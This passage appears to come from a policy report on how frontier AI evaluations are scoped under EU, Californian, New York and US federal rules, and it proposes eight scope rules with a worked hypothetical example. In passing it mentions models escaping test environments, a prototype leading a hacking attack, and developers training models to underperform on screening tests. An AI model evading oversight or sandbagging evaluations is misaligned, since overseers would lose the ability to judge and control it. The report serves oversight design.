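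The same guideline can also help a developer keep relying on an old evaluation. The Code requires a full assessment before a model is placed on the market, which the Act defines as the first time it becomes available there. If later versions all count as the same model, this automatic requirement applies only once. After that, a new assessment depends on Measure 7.6, and the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, interprets the guidelines to mean that the original developer's later work "never" creates a new model.

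A developer with a weak update process could therefore truthfully say it had assessed the model, even if customers were now using a version with different training and better tools. The six-month rule limits this problem for the strongest models. For other models, the unified definition prevents gaming only if the developer applies Measure 7.6 honestly or the AI Office checks.

Older models raise the same difficulty. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into line with the Act, and the Commission applies this deadline to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A version released in 2026 but built on a training run from early 2025 could therefore appear to qualify for the later date. A developer that used this argument would be treating the new version as part of the older model to delay its duties.

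### Changes by other companies

If another company modifies the model, the Commission applies a different test. That company takes on a developer's duties only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission checks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. If the company does not know the original amount and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

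The one-third test spares thousands of small firms from assessing a model each time they adapt it to their own documents. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold. But the test, like Ireland's limits for planting on bogs, measures size, and even a small amount of training can remove a model's refusals or teach it a dangerous subject. The wider wording about significant changes gives the Commission some room to act in such cases, though a company below one third will probably assume it is exempt.

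Several companies can also each stay below the one-third threshold while their combined training exceeds it. Suppose the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. One company adds 9 × 10²⁴, or 30%, and a second company adds the same amount to the modified version. Together they have added 60% to the original training. If the original developer had done the same work, it would have remained responsible for the risks from all of it.

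### Models that never go on sale

The European rules are least certain for models used only inside a company. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But the Commission treats internal use as a market release when a model runs processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. A model that operates a company's customer service would probably count as released, while a research prototype in a hacking test might not.

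Whether the Act covers the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face may depend on how OpenAI trained it. If it came from the same initial training run as a model already on sale, it counts as part of that model's lifecycle under the guidelines, even though OpenAI never meant to release it. If it came from a separate run, OpenAI could argue that it was outside the Act. Under the Code, a signatory may continue to develop or use a model, including internally, only if it finds the risks acceptable. But the Code's fixed deadline for a full assessment is the market release.

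The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the Act means. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the summer's incidents had raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

### European enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. It had promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that fell short as acting in good faith. The Deep Think upgrade, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.3-Codex all came out during that year. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

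It used the first of these powers on August 24, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests and that those with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the Commission also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents after it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

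In September, a spokesman for the European Commission said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The steps made public by early December were still mainly requests for information.

The power to evaluate models could matter most for scope, because the Commission would choose what to test. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's AI Office can use this power when a company's information is insufficient or when the Act's scientific panel raises an alert. Under a 2026 regulation on EUR-Lex, the Commission's decision to evaluate a model must specify the access it needs, which can include internal access, source code and the model's weights. The Commission could ask for a model's multi-agent mode or the version with the browser on.

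The AI Office may not be able to do this often. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on the developer's own rules. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what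 extent outsiders took part.

The statute leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company decides whether a change is big enough to require a new report. One company could set the threshold at a 10-point rise on a benchmark, and another could rely on its staff's judgment. The law also sets no standard for scaffolds, tools or elicitation, so a developer could meet the reporting duty by testing a bare model, if its framework allowed that.

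SB 53 covers internal use in two ways. A large developer's framework must explain how it handles catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. The public does not automatically see these summaries, and the developer still decides how deep the assessment goes.

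A large developer must follow the framework it has published. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, which is why the Midas Project could bring its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex to the state. The duty also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can loosen its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. This clause could apply to scope more directly. If a company tested one mode of a product and announced that the whole product was safe, the state could ask whether the statement was misleading without first deciding whether the tests were adequate.

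New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that made it similar to California's law, so it leaves developers most of the same choices. It differs mainly in oversight. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish annual reports, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The office's staff could eventually notice when companies set the scope of their evaluations too narrowly, but the law does not give the office the detailed elicitation standard that the European AI Office has.

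### The White House accord

The federal commitments are newer and much less specific. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are carrying out an accord signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

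These deadlines leave open who decides what the auditors examine. The order of the dates may favour the companies. They are to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first contracts could fix the scope first. Standards for internal controls might also cover only procedures, such as who approves a release. An auditor could then confirm that a company had followed its procedure for testing a model without checking whether it had tested the right version.

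The table compares the rules on the five boundaries. The last column covers only the commitments in the December announcement.

| Boundary | EU Code and guidelines | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | All versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced | Developer's framework decides which version to test | Close to California's approach | No term announced |
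| Configuration | Must match expected use and the abilities of likely misusers | No standard for tools or scaffolds | No detailed standard | No term announced |
| Releases that need a test | First market release, then material changes; every six months for top models, with exceptions | Report for new models and "substantially modified" versions, as the developer defines them | Close to California's approach | Deadlines apply to companies, not releases |
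| Uses | Products and some internal use; prototypes uncertain | Public deployment, plus summaries of internal risk assessments to the state | Close to California's approach, with faster incident reports | Internal controls; details due January 31, 2027 |
| Category | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can add models | Above 10²⁶ operations; developer sets its own capability thresholds | Close to California's approach | Six named companies |

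## Proposed scope rules for frontier model evaluations

Even the EU's code lets a developer make the first decision on most questions of scope. A regulator could remove much of that discretion by adopting the eight rules below, and an auditor could write the same rules into a contract. These proposals draw on the AI cases and the environmental rulings, and nobody has tried them as a set.

1. For each severe risk, the developer tests the most capable configuration it will offer, with the scaffolds and tools that come with it.
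2. If one release depends on another for its function or for much of its ability, the developer evaluates them together.
3. The evaluation includes every addition that the developer has planned or announced. Anything it releases within the next three months counts as planned unless it can show otherwise.
4. The developer measures change from the last version that had a full evaluation.
5. The developer may rely on an earlier model's evaluation only if it publishes a comparison of the two models for each risk, with a date on which the reliance ends.
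6. The developer lists every configuration, use and risk it left out, with a reason for each.
7. If the regulator or an outside evaluator disputes the scope, someone whom the developer does not choose decides.
8. A change needs no new full evaluation if it adds no tool, mode or computing budget, removes no safeguard, and keeps the model's score on a quick test of each risk within a margin that the regulator has set in advance.

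The three-month period is a suggestion, and a regulator would have to adjust it with experience.

### Testing the product and what is planned for it

The rule on configurations follows the Madrid ring road ruling, in which the CJEU held that an assessment must cover the use of the finished road as well as the building work. An AI developer's customers also use a finished product. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing updates in the configuration the developer will deploy, because a change to memory, tool policies or workflows can alter behaviour even when the model's weights stay the same. The developer has to identify the most capable configuration separately for each risk, since Google's Deep Think mode was better at puzzles but worse at hacking.

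Developers should run capability tests with safeguards off and refusal tests with safeguards on. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using models that are now old. Chemistry scores alone would have made OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o look equally risky, because both models answered 70–75% of the questions correctly. But when given realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

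The comparison with Madrid fails when outsiders can change the product. A city decides which junctions its road has, but a developer that sells direct access to a model does not control which scaffolds customers attach, so it should also test the model with the best publicly available scaffold. This test would still miss scaffolds invented later, which is one reason results should expire. The Brussels Airport ruling also gives little support for a new evaluation when only the computing budget rises, though California's oil well ruling supports it better.

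The rule on connected releases comes from *Thomas v. Peterson* and *Delaware Riverkeeper*. A coding agent cannot run without its model, just as the timber sales in Idaho could not happen without the road. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a technical reason to test such parts together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm inside a scaffold that links many tool calls.

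But everything an AI company sells depends on its models, so a rule based only on dependence would group all its releases together for years. A time window can narrow the rule. In *Delaware Riverkeeper*, all four pipeline upgrades were under review or construction within about a year. A year is too long for software, since Google published model cards for four Flash models in about 15 weeks. Three months would cover a planned series without tying a new product to one from the previous winter.

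*Laurel Heights* is the precedent for including planned additions. The court treated a dean's letter and a chancellor's newsletter as evidence of what the university would do with its building. A launch calendar or a sales contract could serve the same purpose for an AI product. But a company's plans are more confidential than a public university's, so the regulator or auditor would need to see them in private. Company plans also change faster, and a planned tool may not exist when testing begins. In that case, the developer could test a prototype or a similar public tool, then run a quick check on the finished version before release.

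Developers would have a reason to declare their plans if doing so saved them work later. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes a precedent in the EU's AI Act. For high-risk systems that keep learning after release, the Act gives special treatment to changes that the provider decided on in advance. Under a similar arrangement for frontier models, an addition that the developer had already evaluated could go live after only the quick check.

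### Measuring change and relying on old results

The baseline rule draws on the Zion case, where the agency's baseline hid most of the growth in flights. The analogy is incomplete because the court wanted the total noise from all aircraft over the park, while this rule covers only one developer's models. Noise also has a standard unit, whereas a developer needs a different test of model ability for each risk.

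A regulator should set the baseline, because developers can change their own. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, describes a framework that had required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort. The developer replaced this requirement with risk reports every three to six months, and announced the new schedule without mentioning that it had dropped the old trigger. A trigger based only on training would still repeat the flaw in Ireland's limits for planting on bogs, because it would miss changes that involve no training, such as giving a model a new browser.

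Measuring from the last fully evaluated version also requires knowing which version that was. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found none that let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the published evaluation. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 uses names such as "gpt-5-thinking" without linking them to the dated versions customers can select. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. The problem is solvable. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so any change produces a new code.

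The Los Angeles subway case supports relying on an earlier evaluation under some conditions. The court accepted a short assessment of the first four miles partly because a full statement had already covered them. The comparison is weaker for retrained models, because retraining can change a model in unexpected ways, while the route of those four miles stayed the same.

The comparison therefore has to use a test that can detect a difference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. On a virology test in which the model picked one answer to each question, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A developer that used only the easier format could honestly have reported no improvement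 and relied on o1's evaluation.

Developers can reuse some of the work from earlier evaluations. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) suggests reusing task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of a system, while gathering new evidence about a model's answers after a material change. It adds that evidence about an old model does not apply to a new one by default, even when releases are frequent. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to explain when a test remains valid for new models and what would require them to reconsider it. An expiry date would add a limit that takes no judgment to apply. Six months would match the EU's interval for the most capable models, whereas an environmental study of a landscape can stay useful for years.

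The exemption for small changes has to satisfy the Irish ruling, which allowed a state to exempt a class of small projects only if their combined effects were unlikely to be significant. Measuring the margin from the last full evaluation would account for one developer's accumulated changes. The exemption departs from the oil well ruling, in which California's Supreme Court objected to agencies carrying out a small review just to decide whether they needed a larger one. That objection is weaker for software, because an automated test may take only hours and a developer that updates its model every week could not run 52 full evaluations a year.

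Developers should still record exempt changes. Abraham and Bucknall propose three levels of response: a full re-evaluation after a large change in ability or refusals, updated documentation when behaviour drifts, and a logged disclosure when the developer changes a component such as a system prompt or safety filter. Their thresholds are only illustrations.

Removing a safeguard should end the exemption even if the model's capabilities don't change. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts reduced safety features as a reason to bring an internal model into scope. It also proposes a comprehensive new report within 14 days when a change significantly invalidates the earlier safety argument.

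### Listing exclusions and settling disputes

Two Californian cases help separate good reasons for leaving something out from bad ones. San Diego unlawfully postponed analyzing whole categories of harm, while Tiburon lawfully left out a site where no building had been proposed. Similarly, a developer could fairly explain that a tool does not exist yet, but that would not excuse skipping biology evaluations altogether. xAI gave a reason that outsiders could examine for the missing multi-agent result on MASK, but it gave none for the missing weapons tests.

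Public lists carry a risk of misuse that environmental reports seldom do. For example, a statement that nobody has tested whether a model's browser could help with weapons could encourage someone to try it. To avoid this, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the developer give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them.

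A list is useful only if someone can reject a bad reason, as the judges did in *Delaware Riverkeeper*. The analogy with American environmental law is weakest here, because NEPA binds federal agencies, and a court can overturn an agency's approval if the review was inadequate. The proposed rules would bind companies, and an American developer generally needs no formal approval to release a model, so a court would have no approval to overturn. A legislature would have to create a duty and a penalty, or a customer would have to put them in a contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend starting with government purchasing, which would reach only companies that want to sell to the government.

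The decision would also have to come quickly. Tennessee Gas had built all four projects by the time its opponents won. For a model release, the decision-maker might have ten business days to decide, during which the developer would hold back only the disputed feature. The decision-maker must also be free to disagree with the developer. Since *Seven County*, American judges have had to accept any choice of scope within a broad range, and an AI regulator that followed that standard would rarely change the scope a developer chose.

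The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves open who decides when they are appropriate. Brundage and colleagues go much further and want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as problems emerge, and disagreements to go to arbitration. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may.

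Outsiders also need permission to collect evidence. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that ban benchmarking or could discourage it. They propose legal protection for testing in the public interest.

### What earlier proposals already cover

Four existing proposals overlap with these rules. Staufer and colleagues proposed audit cards, which are mainly about disclosure. When they scored existing reports, they gave full marks for admitting that a step was missing and justifying the omission. This avoids penalizing honesty about gaps, but a thin evaluation can still score well.

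STREAM has a similar limit because it is designed to judge the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. It calls for developers to report which version they tested and, if that was not the released one, to estimate the difference in ability. They should also report the tools, the scaffold, the limits on computing power, and any results under alternative conditions, or state that they tried no alternatives. Reed and colleagues applied the standard to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which came out before the standard was published. None of the three reports fully described how the developer had elicited the model's abilities, and none specified what evidence would overturn its conclusions.

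Brundage and colleagues have the widest view of scope. They describe four ways in which an audit can be right about what it examined and wrong about the company:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved product while a riskier one exists elsewhere.
- The product's settings change after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together.
- The public product is secure, but the systems that store the model are not.

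They therefore want auditors to consider the whole company, including its internal models, and conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. But they acknowledge no agreement exists on how large a change should trigger a new review.

The last proposal concerns how much access outside evaluators get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers, which might suit a minor update. The middle level adds limited access to the model's internals and suits a significant jump in ability. The highest gives full access, including the ability to retrain the model, for exceptional advances or decisions that depend on the result. A developer that could classify its own update as minor could thereby limit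 outsiders' access, so the scheme needs an agreed test for which updates are minor.

| Proposed rule | Staufer and colleagues | McCaslin and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable configuration | Report what was in scope, such as the model or its scaffold | Report version, tools, scaffold and computing limits | Check that the tested system matches the product | Deeper access, to find more abilities |
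| Connected releases | Not covered | Not covered | Consider the whole company | Not covered |
| Planned additions | Not covered | Not covered | Company warns auditors of coming changes | Not covered |
| Fixed baseline | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Limited reliance | State when a result expires | Estimate the gap between tested and released versions | Conclusions lapse after material changes | Not covered |
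| Listed exclusions | Report and justify limitations | State if no alternative conditions were tested | List exclusions with reasons | Not covered |
| Outside decision on disputes | Report any independent review | Not covered | Arbitration and an oversight body | Not covered |
| Test for small changes | Examples of changes that make a result obsolete | Not covered | No agreed definition yet | Lowest access level for minor updates |

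A developer could follow both reporting standards perfectly and still evaluate four connected releases separately, provided it described each evaluation well.

### Thirty-six configurations in ten weeks

In a hypothetical example, a developer launches a model in a chat app and adds three features over the next ten weeks. Customers can then choose among three modes (chat, coding agent or several agents), four tool sets (none, code execution, a browser, or both) and three computing budgets (low, medium or high). If every combination works, there are 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 configurations.

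| Week | Release | Configurations available | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model in chat mode | 3 | First round, before week 0 |
| 3 | Coding agent with code execution | 12 | First round |
| 6 | Browser | 24 | First round with a prototype, then a quick check |
| 10 | Multi-agent mode | 36 | Second round, before week 10 |

The coding agent and the browser were on the launch calendar from the start, and both depend on the model, so the developer evaluates the first three releases together. Staff first proposed the multi-agent mode in week 4. Because it is released within three months of the first evaluation, the developer has to show that it was not part of the original plan, and uses dated design documents to do so. The developer then evaluates the multi-agent mode separately.

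The developer first screens configurations with quick tests of hacking and biology, the two severe risks in this example, to decide which ones need a full evaluation. Each test has 200 tasks, so the scores of two equally capable configurations could differ by almost 10 percentage points by chance. The developer starts with the high computing budget, which leaves eight combinations of mode and tools to test in the first round and four in the second. The table shows the share of hacking tasks solved.

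| Mode | No tools | Code execution | Browser | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 31% | 40% | 36% | 44% |
| Coding agent | 34% | 57% | 41% | 62% |
| Several agents | 43% | 66% | 49% | 75% |

In the first round, the coding agent scores highest with both tools, but only 5 points higher than with code execution alone. That difference could be luck, so the developer picks the version with more tools for a full evaluation.

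The biology results are less predictable. Chat mode scores 61% with the browser, more than any other combination in the first round, but only 48% with both tools, because the model writes software instead of reading about the experiment. A developer that switched on every tool would have missed the browser-only configuration, which gets the second full evaluation.

In the second round, several agents with both tools solve 75% of the hacking tasks, 13 percentage points more than the best configuration from the first round. This multi-agent configuration gets the third full evaluation. No multi-agent configuration scores above 61% in biology, so the developer adds no further configuration for that risk.

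In each round, the developer also tests the leading combination for each risk at the two lower budgets to check whether more computing power makes it worse, and finds that it does not. The developer runs 34 quick tests: 24 at the high budget, eight at the lower budgets and two on the finished browser. The three full evaluations use new tasks because a configuration may lead in screening partly by luck. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* likewise recommends judging a new version independently of the scores used to select it.

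Refusals need separate tests in all three modes, with the safeguards on, because the capability ranking does not show which mode refuses least often.

If the developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model solves half of the hacking tasks, the chat app, which solves 31% at launch, is below the threshold, but the planned coding agent is above it. Evaluating the two releases together does not require launching them together, so the developer can open the chat app on time and hold back the coding agent until its safeguards are ready. If the developer also sells programmers direct access to the model, they could attach a coding scaffold on the first day, so direct access would need the safeguards from the start.

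Screening can still miss capabilities, because the developer tried only the leading combinations at lower budgets and a quick test may give an agent too little time to show what it can do.

### Cost and delay

Suppose a quick test costs $5,000 and a full evaluation costs $300,000. Full evaluations of all 36 configurations would cost $10.8 million. Three full evaluations and 34 quick tests would cost $1.07 million, slightly less than the $1.2 million for one full evaluation for each of the four releases.

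These prices are invented, but Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited outside audit costs between $300,000 and $600,000. A longer one that examines the company more closely might cost $1 million or more. These are small amounts for a developer with annual revenue above $500 million, the level at which California's stricter duties begin, but a smaller company could struggle to pay them. Spending more also cannot shorten a long laboratory trial with human participants, so developers will have to rely on older results from such trials more often and should widen their safety margins accordingly.

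Delay is a more serious objection, given that full environmental impact statements in the United States have taken four or five years on average. The EU's code suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Four such evaluations in a row would take 16 weeks, longer than the ten weeks between the first and last releases in the example. Two joint rounds would take eight weeks. But the joint evaluation could delay the first release, because the developer would have to wait for a prototype of the browser.

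Outside evaluators would also need more time than they sometimes get now. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer should still be able to strengthen a safeguard immediately and test the change afterwards, because waiting would leave customers with the weaker version.

### Paperwork without safety

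A well-scoped study may not change the final decision. The Federal Aviation Administration spent almost four years on its second review of the St. George airport and then approved it again. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards could turn audits into box-ticking.

Scope rules should apply to tests that are tied to a decision, because the rules determine what a developer finds out but not what it does next. In the example, the 62% score matters because the framework requires safeguards at 50%. Under xAI's current framework, which relies on an overall judgment, the same score would not by itself require any action.

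A regulator could also check whether the rules justify the work they require. Each year, it could order full evaluations of a few changes that had qualified as small. If these evaluations kept finding nothing new, the regulator could widen the margin. If they found abilities that the quick tests had missed, it should narrow the margin or replace the tests.

### Less disclosure and new ways to game the rules

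Every exclusion a developer publishes is something critics and lawyers can attack. xAI drew criticism after it published a failing score for Grok Code Fast 1. If the rules applied only to what companies chose to publish, a company's safest response would be to publish less.

To prevent this, the regulator should receive the full list of exclusions and treat any configuration missing from it as untested. The public could see a shorter version. Documents are still a poor substitute for access to the models. Cohere, for example, had the highest percentage score in Abraham and Bucknall's ranking of disclosure practices, but its terms of use prohibit benchmarking.

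Developers would also find ways around the rules. They could stop writing down their plans, or release a feature a day after the three-month period ends. Separate application dates were one reason Algonquin's pipeline expansions did not need a joint review. Under the proposed rules, a developer that waited could evaluate the new feature separately but would still have to evaluate it. The feature would go through screening, and the developer would have to measure the change from the last full evaluation.

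The quick tests are more tempting to game. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to do badly on them, or stop improving a feature just short of the margin. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders secret questions, but they expect these measures only to reduce the problem.

An auditor could add random checks of the 33 configurations in the example that never get a full evaluation. If five of them were more dangerous than the developer had reported, two random picks would include at least one of those five about 28% of the time. That might deter a developer facing a large penalty, but the auditor would probably find more by also choosing configurations that looked suspicious.
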